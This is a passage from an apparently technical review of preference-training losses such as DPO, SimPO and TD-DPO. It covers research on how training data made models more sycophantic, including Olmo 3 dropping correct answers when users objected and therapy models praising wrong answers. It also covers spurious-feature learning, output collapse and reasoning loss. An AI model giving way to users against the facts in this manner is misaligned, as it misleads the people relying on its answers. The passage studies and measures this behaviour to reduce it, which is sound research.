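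Their main test, in which the user objects to a correct answer without suggesting another, is narrow. The model had to answer briefly and without explanation, and its second answer had to be a single letter. In a normal conversation, it could explain why it stands by its answer. The questions were also easy, because the researchers used only those that all 49 models in their study answered correctly, about 7% of the full benchmark.

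Only 4% of Olmo 3's preference pairs involve more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. To look for subtler causes, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how much each response endorsed the user's stated view. Chosen and rejected responses scored almost the same on average. When the user's view was false and exactly one of the two responses endorsed it, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. The labels therefore tended to favour correcting the user, yet the trained model gave in to the user more often.

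Blank and colleagues then trained the SFT model again on each of the two main parts of the data. Pairs with a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B raised its rate to 38.1%, while the pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected raised it to 21.1%.

When one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, a label amounts to a statement about who wrote what. The reward that best explains such labels is

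$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give the response. Training therefore rewards writing like the first model and unlike the second. Qwen3-32B switched answers in 13.6% of cases and Qwen3-0.6B in 0.6%, so giving way to the user is one of the things that distinguish them. The student never saw them do it, and must have picked it up from differences in how they write on other subjects.

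Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by training 15 new models on responses from different pairs of teachers, always from the same family. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). Reversing the original labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B wrote the chosen responses, lowered the student's rate to 0.6%, from 35% according to the paper's main text or 38.1% according to its full results.

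### Sycophantic teachers or larger teachers

The more sycophantic teacher was usually also the larger one, so the experiment does not fully separate the two. A few pairings help to do so:

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Teachers' own rates | Student's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | 11.9% |
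| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 6.6% |

The student's sycophancy rate started at 12.5%. In the OLMo 2 pairings, the smaller teacher is more sycophantic, and the student's rate rose when that teacher wrote the chosen responses, which supports Blank and colleagues' explanation. But Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and the student's rate still doubled when Qwen3-14B wrote the chosen responses.

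The full results list 16 pairings of single teachers. Across these pairings, the ratio of the teachers' parameter counts predicts the outcome with an R-squared of about 0.8, at least as well as the ratio of their sycophancy rates does. The student may therefore have partly learned something else that larger models do more, such as following instructions closely. Several of the objections are instructions, for example to try again or to correct the answer.

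Reversing the labels made the student hold its ground far more against a vague objection than against a specific suggestion. It switched answers in only 0.6% of cases in the main test, where the objection was vague, but in 81.7% of cases when the user named a wrong answer.

### Other losses, and the fall in Tülu 3

Blank and colleagues also trained the Olmo 3 SFT model on the same preference data with six other losses that contrast good and bad responses. Some second answers contained no readable letter, and the sycophancy rate leaves them out:

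| Training | Sycophantic agreement | Unreadable second answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model before further training | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

SimPO exceeded DPO by almost eight points. It used β = 2 and γ = 1, the same values as in the worked example. The DPO runs were probably not standard DPO, because an appendix lists their method as "dpo_norm" with β = 5, which suggests that they also averaged over tokens. If so, SimPO's higher rate cannot come from length normalisation, but it could come from its lack of a reference model, its target margin or a larger effective update. The figures for IPO and APO-Down are less reliable because many of their answers were unreadable.

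SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's rise. This fits the idea that most of the effect comes from the contrast between the two teachers, though the SFT run also used a different learning rate.

DPO can lower sycophancy as well as raise it. In the official Tülu 3 8B model, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. The chosen responses in its preference data came from several models rather than a single teacher. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but used Qwen3-32B for every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B for every rejected one, the rate rose to 27.0%. With Olmo 3's preference data, it rose to 28.6%. All three runs started from the same model, so the preference data determined whether sycophancy rose or fell.

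The result again depends on how the user objects. When the user named a wrong answer, the Tülu 3 SFT model gave way in 71.4% of cases. Both retrained models gave way in about 60%, even though their rate on the main test more than doubled. A developer could therefore have reported either an increase or a decrease in sycophancy from the same training run, depending on which test they used.

### Why filtering failed for sycophancy

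Blank and colleagues tried the activation method that had worked on OLMo 2. They ranked Olmo 3's preference pairs by how closely each pair matched the change in sycophancy, removed up to 60,000 of them and trained the model again. The rate of sycophancy did not fall.

Another method, logit-linear selection, looks for pairs that would push a model towards a trait described in an instruction. Here the instruction was to give in when someone disputes the model's answer. A pair ranked highly if giving the SFT model this instruction raised the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. Student models trained on the top 25,000 pairs were at most three percentage points more sycophantic than those trained on a random 25,000, and with Olmo 3's own training settings there was no difference. The method did work on an older preference dataset.

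Training on random subsets of the Qwen pairs suggests why. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, 31.1% with 75,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Random subsets produced the behaviour, so it cannot depend on a few rare pairs. The increase also slowed as the data grew, so removing even a large share of the pairs leaves enough to produce most of the effect. Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 pairs, less than a quarter of the dataset.

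OLMo 2's harmful compliance depended on a minority of pairs that openly rewarded it, and removing those pairs helped. Filtering cannot work this way if every pair contributes a little to the behaviour. Blank and colleagues instead suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge select responses from a large pool of models. Matching teachers requires knowing before training which behaviour to measure, and matching them on one behaviour does not match them on others.

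### A theorem on spurious correlations

Moya and colleagues divide features into core ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which don't. They prove that DPO gives weight to spurious features even with perfect labels and unlimited data. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) explain this result in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* and say that it also applies to the reward models used in RLHF.

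The proof also assumes that the model's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features, that training changes only the weights, and that no combination of spurious features perfectly matches any combination of core ones. The margins must also stay well below 1, so that the weights change only modestly.

The case of one core feature c and one spurious feature s shows where the spurious weight comes from. For small margins, the DPO loss is lowest when

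$$w_s \propto \mu_s - \frac{\Sigma_{sc}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\, \mu_c$$

μ_s and μ_c are the average differences between chosen and rejected responses in each of the two features, Σ_sc is the average product of the two differences, and Σ_cc is the average squared difference in the core feature. The first term is the direct effect of an average difference, such as more bold text in chosen responses. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, comes from the correlation between the two features.

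So balancing a feature between chosen and rejected responses is not always enough. Suppose both contain the same amount of bold text on average, so μ_s is zero. If the chosen response tends to be better by a wider margin when it also has more bold text, Σ_sc is positive and the model ends up with a negative weight on bold text.

The two terms can also cancel, so the weight on the spurious feature is usually, but not always, nonzero. They cancel if the spurious difference is a fixed multiple of the core difference plus unrelated noise, because the spurious feature then adds no information about the label. Even then, a run that stops early can leave some weight on the feature, since the first updates follow the average difference alone.

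More data from the same source cannot remove the weight, because the averages in the formula stay the same. Thornley and colleagues confirmed this on small neural networks with artificial data. In their hardest test, they reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality, so a model relying on those features would choose badly. Accuracy was about 25% whether the network had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

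### Training on ties

Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses. The developer either labels each tie at random or includes it twice, once with each response as the chosen one. The DPO loss itself does not change. For a tie with both labels, the average loss is

$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right]$$

which is lowest at m = 0, where the model has no preference between the two. If the model prefers one response by a margin of 2, the label that agrees with it has a weight of 0.12 in the gradient and the opposite label has 0.88. The disagreement therefore wins, and the margin shrinks. The two responses have the same core features, so training can shrink the margin only by reducing the weight on spurious features that differ between them.

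Training on ties doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features, as long as the tied responses happen to differ in them. This is an advantage over building pairs in which the better response deliberately has less of a known spurious feature. Training on such pairs also has no natural stopping point, so too many of them could make the model avoid the feature, whereas ties stop changing the model's preferences once it is indifferent between the tied responses.

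In linear models, ties cut the spurious weights to about a third of their previous size. In the neural networks, making ties 25% of the training set raised accuracy on the reversed test from about 25% to 70% once the set contained 32,000 pairs. Thornley and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better, and irrelevant details such as lobby size almost perfectly tracked quality during training:

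| Training data | Same correlations | No correlations | Reversed correlations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The figures are accuracies. The models trained with ties also had more training data, because the ties were added to the ordinary pairs. The larger amount of data could explain some of the gain from 64% to 77%, but not the 10-point gap between the last two rows, because both sets of ties were the same size.

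Ties differ in how much they help, and some do harm. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. A tie with several spurious differences can increase the model's overall reliance on them, because reducing one weight forces the others to adjust. Computing each tie's effect exactly requires the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of computation for a language model. A rule that takes less is to train a model on ordinary pairs first, then pick the ties on which it has the largest margin in either direction.

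They tested the rule on the same 1B Llama model with another version of the hotel task. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, the chosen response was always the safer one but usually also contained more copies of an emoji. Accuracy there was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The advantage disappeared as the number of selected ties approached the full pool.

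In these tasks, the researchers could make ties by changing details they knew were irrelevant. With real responses, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good. Thornley and colleagues suggest using pairs that annotators call equal, which they believe some companies already collect and discard, or asking a model to rewrite a response without changing its quality. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* objected that such judgements measure only how good an answer looks after careful inspection. The reply conceded that tie training cannot correct errors in those judgements, and can only reduce reliance on features that differ between answers the judge considers equal.

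Neither study tested ties on sycophancy or verbosity in a production model, and both measured accuracy rather than how often a behaviour appears in free text. For Olmo 3, the tied responses would have to differ in the same ways that Qwen3-32B's writing differs from Qwen3-0.6B's. Equally good answers from the two models might differ in these ways, but they may be hard to find because one model is more than 50 times the size of the other.

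## Repetition, failure to stop and collapse of the output

A model that has become more sycophantic still writes answers that people can judge. With stronger training, the model may repeat one fragment of text or never finish its answer, and the rate of any other behaviour then means little. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., 2026) traced one form of this collapse to a change inside the model that barely affects a loss on preference pairs.

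### Accurate ranking, unusable text

Li and colleagues' main experiment used 5,383 driving prompts, each with four responses ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. They trained Llama-2-7B to prefer each response to all those ranked below it. The loss scored a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. With only two responses per prompt, this loss is the same as SimPO's without the target margin. However, β was mostly 0.12, far below SimPO's usual 2 to 2.5.

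After three passes through the data (504 steps), the model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, and almost all of that repeated the token "textt". The researchers fed the model rejected responses one token at a time and compared its predictions with the original model's. They found that 89% of the probability that other tokens had lost had moved to "textt".

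They repeated the training on other models, 17 in total, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original training length. A single token came to dominate the output in 12 of them, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Phi-3-mini did not meet the criterion for collapse but still repeated "speed" in 39% of its samples.

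The squeezing effect does not explain these results, because it moves probability to tokens that are already likely. The tokens that came to dominate the output here typically started 17 to 39 nats below the most likely ones.

### A shift that the loss barely registers

A language model computes its token scores from the hidden state, as in the three-token example of displacement. Li and colleagues subtracted the original model's hidden state from the trained model's at each position of a rejected response and averaged the differences:

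$$\bar b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{base}}\right)$$

Averaging again over many responses gives the common-mode offset. The residual is what remains of the change at a particular position after subtracting that offset.

The offset pointed in nearly the same direction across responses. Offsets computed from single responses had a median cosine above 0.97 with their overall average, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The cosine between the offsets of chosen and rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

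The worked pair from the DPO and SimPO sections shows how such a shift can leave a loss unchanged. The chosen response has an average log-probability of −1.2 nats per token, and the rejected response −1.5. Suppose some unrelated token has a log-probability of −20 at every position, and a shared shift raises its score by 30 without changing any other score. This gives the token 99.995% of the probability and lowers every other token's log-probability by 10 nats. The two responses now average −11.2 and −11.5, so the chosen one still leads by 0.3 nats per token. SimPO's loss on the pair is still 0.913, although the model would now write almost nothing but the unrelated token.

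Measured offsets behave similarly. Li and colleagues took the offset from a Llama-2 model that had collapsed after training on UltraFeedback pairs and added it to the original model. The average log-probability of chosen responses fell by 14.5 nats per token and that of rejected responses by 15.2, so the gap between them changed by only 0.7.

Llama-2 also developed a shared shift when Li and colleagues trained it only to imitate the best driving responses, but this shift raised no token's score by more than 3.4. The ranking loss therefore seems to determine the shift's direction and size.

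### The threshold at which one token wins

Whether a token becomes the most probable one depends on two quantities. The base gap, m, is how far the token's score is below that of the original model's top token. The gain, g, is how much the offset raises the token's score relative to that top token's score. Li and colleagues call the ratio g/m the dose. If only the offset changes, the token becomes the most probable one when the dose exceeds one.

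For Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, the median base gap was 17.5 nats. After a gain of 15 nats, the token is still 2.5 nats behind the top token and about a twelfth as probable. Another 5 nats puts it 2.5 nats ahead and makes it about 12 times as probable as that token, so a fairly small further shift can change the output completely. In nine models that the researchers checked every 50 steps, the token went from being the most probable at under 10% of positions to being the most probable at over half of them within 100 to 300 steps.

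Across 510 snapshots taken during training, the token led at most positions only when the median dose was at least one. But a higher dose did not guarantee collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose for the ordinary token "e" reached 2.75, but "e" led at only 29% of positions and the text stayed nearly as fluent as before. The dose does not include the residual, which can work against the offset.

A shift in the direction of a token's output vector raises that token's score more when the vector is longer. This helps explain why models often collapsed onto rare fragments such as "textt", although Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf" when trained on UltraFeedback.

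When the output collapsed also depended on the learning rate summed over all steps, the same quantity that sets the margin in the earlier calculation for one-sided labels. Li and colleagues used two runs that updated all of Llama-2's parameters to predict that another would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250.

### Adding, hiding and removing the offset

To test whether the offset causes the collapse, Li and colleagues added it to the hidden states of a model that had not had preference training. The same token then dominated the output on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not have this effect. Half of the offset was enough to make the token the top prediction at nearly all positions of the rejected responses, but a quarter was not.

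During training, they also subtracted the offset from the hidden states used to score rejected responses, so increasing the offset could no longer lower those scores. In the main Llama-2 experiment, the offset kept most of its size but no longer favoured a particular token, and the model did not collapse.

Finally, they took the collapsed driving model and subtracted the offset's effect on the token scores while it generated text for 60 prompts at temperature 0:

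| Subtracted during generation | Degenerate samples |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% |
| The effect on "textt" only | 22% |
| Half of the effect on every token | 0% |
| All of the effect on every token | 7% |

Suppressing only "textt" left some samples degenerate because a rare Cyrillic token took its place. The shift therefore caused the degeneration, rather than anything special about "textt". Removing the offset let the model continue text normally, but it still did not write answers in the required format, which it had never learned.

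### How far each loss keeps pushing

DPO and SimPO both produce a common-mode offset, but they differ in how long they keep pushing on a pair. Li and colleagues define a loss's demand as the margin per token beyond which it has practically stopped pushing. A logistic loss never stops completely, so they set the limit at a scaled margin of 5, where a pair's weight is about 1% of its value at zero margin. The demands are

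$$\text{per-token loss: } \frac{5}{\beta}, \qquad \text{SimPO: } \frac{5+\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{5}{\beta\,|y|}$$

The collapsing loss, with β = 0.12, has a demand of about 42 nats per token. The demand is 2.4 nats per token for SimPO with β = 2.5 and γ = 1, and about 0.3 for DPO with β = 0.1 and responses of 182 tokens, the average in these data.

The researchers trained with each loss on about 15,700 UltraFeedback pairs, for three passes (the base budget) or nine. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, then compared a sample from each trained model with one from its starting model on 300 held-out prompts. In the table, the first figure in each of the last two columns is for three passes and the second for nine:

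| Loss and starting model | Demand (nats per token) | Degenerate samples | Win rate over starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-token loss, Llama-2-7B | 42 | 99% / – | 25% / – |
| Per-token loss with a reference model, Llama-2-7B | 42 | 99% / 99% | 26% / 17% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 3% / 1% | 68% / 66% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 0.7% / 80% | 10% / 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 30% / 86% | 13% / 3% |
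| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 1.3% / 0% | 63% / 34% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. The reference log-probabilities are constants, so they cannot stop a shift that lowers the log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount. DPO's stability in these runs must come from something else, and Li and colleagues attribute it to low demand.

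The table exaggerates the difference between DPO and SimPO, because the DPO runs trained only an adapter (a small set of added weights), while the SimPO runs shown updated every parameter. When only an adapter was trained with SimPO on Llama-2, 28% of samples were degenerate after nine passes, compared with 80% when every parameter was updated. The 28% is still far above DPO's 1%.

Most of these models had not been through SFT, which developers normally do before preference training. The SimPO run that started after SFT did not collapse into repetition. Li and colleagues repeated the per-token, reference-free run with two more random seeds, and it collapsed onto "Conf" each time. Each of the other rows comes from a single run.

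Low demand may not fully explain why DPO holds up. In runs with β as low as 0.0003, where DPO's demand is about 92 nats per token, the final dose still did not pass one. Summing over tokens may also give DPO some protection. If a shared shift lowers every token in the worked pair by 10 nats, the 100-token chosen response loses 1,000 nats and the 40-token rejected response loses 400. With β = 0.1, DPO's margin falls by 60 and its loss rises steeply, whereas SimPO's margin does not change. When the rejected response is longer, the same shift widens DPO's margin, but the loss on that pair cannot fall below zero. Training on both kinds of pair would therefore discourage a large shift.

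*SPO* proposes Self Preference Optimization, which replaces the logistic loss with a function called SiLU to address the same tendency to keep increasing the margin. SiLU is lowest at a finite margin and rises beyond it, so increasing the margin indefinitely does not keep lowering the loss. The paper reports a 7% benchmark improvement over SimPO, but this does not show whether the method would prevent a shared shift.

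### Damage that a repetition count misses

After three passes of SimPO training from the original Llama-2 model, the model produced hardly any repetitive or empty samples, but the reward model preferred its output on only 10% of prompts. Many samples were strings of unrelated words, which a standard repetition detector does not flag because they don't repeat. Adding the SimPO offset alone to the original model did not reproduce these strings, so they seem to have a different cause from output dominated by one token.

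The run that began after SFT is more relevant to normal practice. Li and colleagues used the SFT model and settings that SimPO's developers had published. After three passes, the SimPO-trained model won 63% of comparisons with the SFT model. After nine, the share of degenerate samples had fallen from 1.3% to zero, but the win rate had fallen to 34%. A second reward model, ArmoRM, gave almost the same win rates, 65% and then 33%.

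The average log-probability that the SFT model assigned to sampled tokens also fell, from −1.35 nats after three passes to −3.86 after nine. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 26% and 2%. Meanwhile, accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose from 67% to 75%. A developer who chose between these checkpoints by ranking accuracy or by repetition would have picked the later, worse one.

The longer run processed a little over twice as many examples as one pass of the official recipe, with each pair used nine times.

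Across 17 Llama-2 runs with different losses, those that ranked held-out pairs more accurately also tended to have lower win rates, with a rank correlation of −0.78 for Skywork-Reward-V2 and −0.79 for ArmoRM. Much of this correlation comes from differences between the losses. DPO ranked 63% or 64% of pairs correctly and won about two thirds of comparisons, while SimPO ranked 67% to 76% correctly and won at most 10% according to Skywork-Reward-V2. So the correlation doesn't show that a small gain in ranking accuracy makes a particular model worse. The run that began after SFT is better evidence on that point, because only the length of training changed.

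### What controlling the offset achieves

Li and colleagues propose keeping the offset from affecting the loss and adding one or both of two penalties. One penalty keeps the offset short, and the other limits how much it can raise any single token. On the driving data, they also added an SFT term for the best response.

The remedy was tested on four models, each trained for at least as long as it had previously taken to collapse. No single token dominated the output. Between 1.7% and about 12% of samples were degenerate, and the models still ranked 94% to 96% of held-out pairs correctly.

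On UltraFeedback, the SFT term seems to account for most of the improvement in judged quality. These are the win rates over the original Llama-2 model, again according to Skywork-Reward-V2:

| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Per-token loss | 25% |
| Hiding the offset only | 20% |
| Hiding the offset and limiting its effect on single tokens | 17% |
| Full remedy, SFT term with weight 0.1 | 52% |
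| Full remedy, SFT term with weight 1 | 65% |
| SFT term with weight 1, no control of the offset | 64% |
| DPO | 66% to 68% |

Preventing one token from taking over is not enough to make the output good. The full remedy scored no higher than DPO, and only one point higher than adding the SFT term without controlling the offset.

An SFT term does not train the model on what follows the end of the example response. In the driving experiment, Llama-2 trained for nine passes with this term had only 2% degenerate samples, but one token still held 71% of the probability that others had lost. When the SFT term prevented immediate collapse, a single token took over at positions after the answer instead. A model that stops in the right place never reaches those positions, so tests of normal-length answers can miss the problem.

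Controlling the offset can also affect stopping. Li and colleagues trained Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 for six times the base budget with both penalties. This removed the dominant token, but about half of the probability it released went to punctuation and to markers that end the text too early. Penalising the residual as well solved the problem for Olmo 3, but Olmo 2 began to repeat related words.

### When a response does not end

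A model ends its response by producing an end-of-response token, which has a probability like any other token. If the model has the same chance p of producing this token at every step after the answer is complete, it writes an average of (1 − p)/p unnecessary tokens. This is about 0.1 tokens for p = 90%, 9 for p = 10% and 99 for p = 1%. Preference training can change p even if the preference labels have nothing to do with when to stop.

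*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from training models for therapeutic dialogue with autistic children. When a child answers wrongly or changes the subject, the therapist should stay neutral and guide the child back to the question. A sycophantic model instead praises the wrong answer or follows the new topic.

To make training pairs, Lai and colleagues had language models invent wrong or evasive replies by the child, then recorded how a model trained for this therapy responded to each. GPT-4.1 rewrote each response with as few changes as possible, turning sycophantic responses neutral and neutral ones sycophantic. After an expert removed unsuitable examples, 912 pairs remained for training and 182 for testing. The responses are very short, averaging 13 to 17 Chinese characters.

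DPO reduced sycophancy but shifted the probability of the end-of-response marker. It also changed the probabilities of tokens that appeared in both responses more than the researchers' own method did. Both effects correlated with repetition and unusually long outputs.

Judging by the DPO gradient, a label about praise can affect where a response ends. The upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel on any opening words the two share, but not after they diverge. The end marker always comes after that point, so DPO lowers the probability of ending the rejected response where it ended, even though the expert objected only to the praise.

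Token-level Difference DPO (TD-DPO) reduces this unwanted push. It finds the stretches of text that the two responses have in common, then calculates the rejected response's log-probability as a weighted sum:

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{weighted}}(y_l \mid x) = \sum_{t} w_t \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

In the rejected response, tokens that differ from the chosen response typically have a weight above 1, and shared tokens have a weight below 1. The chosen response keeps ordinary weights. If shared tokens have a weight of 0.5 and the end marker counts as shared, training raises the marker's probability at full strength in the chosen response and lowers it at half strength in the rejected one.

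The same imbalance gives a net upward push to the probability of any opening the two replies share, whereas under DPO the upward and downward pushes cancel. TD-DPO therefore contains something like a weak SFT term, which may explain part of its benefit. The pairs were also less alike than "minimal edit" suggests, with an average similarity by edit distance of 37% in the training data and 26% for evasive replies.

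A human expert judged the share of test responses that were not sycophantic:

| Training | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.2% | 32.4% | 35.2% |
| SFT | 60.4% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 79.7% | 81.3% | 87.9% |
| SimPO | 85.2% | 84.6% | 79.1% |
| TD-DPO | 89.0% | 90.7% | 92.9% |

SimPO did better than DPO on two models and worse on the third, so the results do not favour either loss overall. When DeepSeek-v4 judged the Qwen model, TD-DPO scored 90.7% and OTPO, another token-weighting method, scored 91.2%, a difference of one test response. Lai and colleagues nevertheless say that TD-DPO came first in every setting.

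The measure counts only sycophancy, so a response that avoids praising a wrong answer but then repeats itself can still pass. DPO's gain of 16 to 31 points over SFT therefore does not rule out degraded text. The test cases also came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so they are probably easier than unfamiliar conversations.

### Falling accuracy on reasoning problems

When training moves probability to text outside the preference data, the model can also give wrong answers. In one test, SimPO cut accuracy on reasoning problems by 36 points, from 73.5% to 37.5%. By comparison, the Llama-3 model that Meng and colleagues released lost 21 points on school mathematics.

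One proposed safeguard allows preference training to change the model only while the SFT loss stays at its lowest achievable value:

$$\min\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \mathcal{L}^{*}_{\mathrm{SFT}} \le 0$$

In practice, the method penalises exceeding this limit instead of strictly enforcing it. It adds a second penalty when the rejected response has a larger gradient than the chosen one, which is when an update can lower the chosen response's probability.

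With DPO as the preference loss, the safeguard raised accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics in two small models:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| SFT, then DPO with the safeguard | 49.3% | 54.4% |

The safeguarded runs kept training on example solutions during the preference stage, so some of their advantage may come from the extra SFT rather than from the constraint.

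Larger models can give the opposite result for SimPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same software for all of them. SimPO was the worst method on small models but the best at 7 billion parameters, where it scored 85.8% on GSM8K. A large fall in one model is therefore a reason to test reasoning after SimPO training, but a poor predictor of what will happen at another size.

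## Changes to loss, data and monitoring that steady the frequency

Developers have tried to reduce DPO's side effects by changing the loss, the reference model and the preference pairs. Most tests of these changes measure chat win rates or accuracy, so there is usually only indirect evidence that they steady how often a model shows a behaviour. A developer who wants a particular frequency also has to measure it during training.

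### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy for likelihood displacement is an SFT term on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, give this term a weight α and divide it by the response's length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

At α = 1, the imitation term adds an upward push of 0.01 to each of the 100 chosen tokens in the worked pair, compared with 0.0525 from DPO itself. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows, but the imitation term's push stays the same. The two are equal at a margin of about 2.2, and above that the imitation term's push is larger.

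Pang and colleagues tested the term with Llama-2-70B-Chat on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, mainly using pairs of the model's own correct and wrong solutions. One round of training raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1% with the term and to 61.8% without it. Running SFT on the chosen solutions before standard DPO gave only 60.3%. SFT alone reached 65.2% and made the wrong solutions more probable, so DPO's comparison of correct and wrong solutions also contributed to the gain.

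*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), by contrast, reports that adding the term to an iterative form of DPO lowered accuracy. The term did reduce displacement. At one point in the third round, the chosen responses had an average log-probability of −126 nats with the term and −166 without it. But the gap between chosen and rejected responses was also smaller, at 96 nats instead of 184.

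The term has theoretical support too. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives it as a safeguard against over-optimisation and calls the combined method RPO. The guarantee requires only partial coverage of the possible responses, but it applies to reward, not to how often the model shows a behaviour.

Choosing α is difficult because its effect depends on whether the likelihood term is summed over tokens or divided by length. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) calculates that at β = 0.1 and α = 1, the summed term outweighs DPO's push on the chosen response by at least ten to one. With Pang and colleagues' division by length, the same α gives the worked pair an extra push only a fifth as large as DPO's. Two papers that report the same α may therefore use very different amounts of imitation.

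Alternating between the SFT and DPO losses avoids having to choose how much weight to give each. In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to write wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions, each matching a particular student error. The model produced the intended wrong answer 51.6% of the time when training switched between SFT and DPO after every pass through the data, compared with 49.6% for RPO and 48.0% for DPO alone.

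In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding the likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals. But the term also trains the model to imitate everything else in the chosen responses. In Blank and colleagues' comparison, ORPO, whose loss includes a likelihood term, produced more sycophantic agreement than DPO, though the two losses also differ in other ways.

### DPO-Positive and near-identical pairs

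Arka Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in 2024 after finding that DPO could fail on mathematics data. In *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that two solutions to the same problem are often nearly identical, with some differing by a single token. At β = 0.1, DPO's gradient stays strong until the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has grown by about 22 nats. When the responses are long and different, this growth can be spread over hundreds of tokens. When they differ in only one digit, most of it has to come from that digit, so DPO keeps widening the gap long after the model has learned to prefer the correct digit.

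DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\left(0, -\hat r(x,y_w)\right)$$

In the worked pair, the chosen response has an implicit reward of −0.2. With λ = 5, the penalty is 1 and the margin drops from −0.1 to −1.1. The loss now pushes each chosen token up six times as hard as it pushes each rejected token down. Once the chosen response recovers its original probability, the penalty disappears and the loss matches DPO's.

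According to Mao and colleagues, adding likelihood terms to the loss and removing near-identical pairs both prevent collapse on mathematics data, but do poorly on chat benchmarks. Their alternative, the BNF loss, treats each response separately. It pushes a rejected token down less as the token becomes less probable, so a token at half its reference probability gets half the original push. They report chat results close to those of DPO and SimPO, with smaller drops on reasoning tests.

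When the two responses in a pair are similar, the loss can also weight some tokens more than others. TD-DPO kept the probability of the end marker close to the SFT model's, while Lai and colleagues found that it was lower after DPO.

### Limiting the pull of the rejected response

Under DPO, a model can widen the margin indefinitely by making the rejected response less probable. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO limits this by replacing the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

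$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

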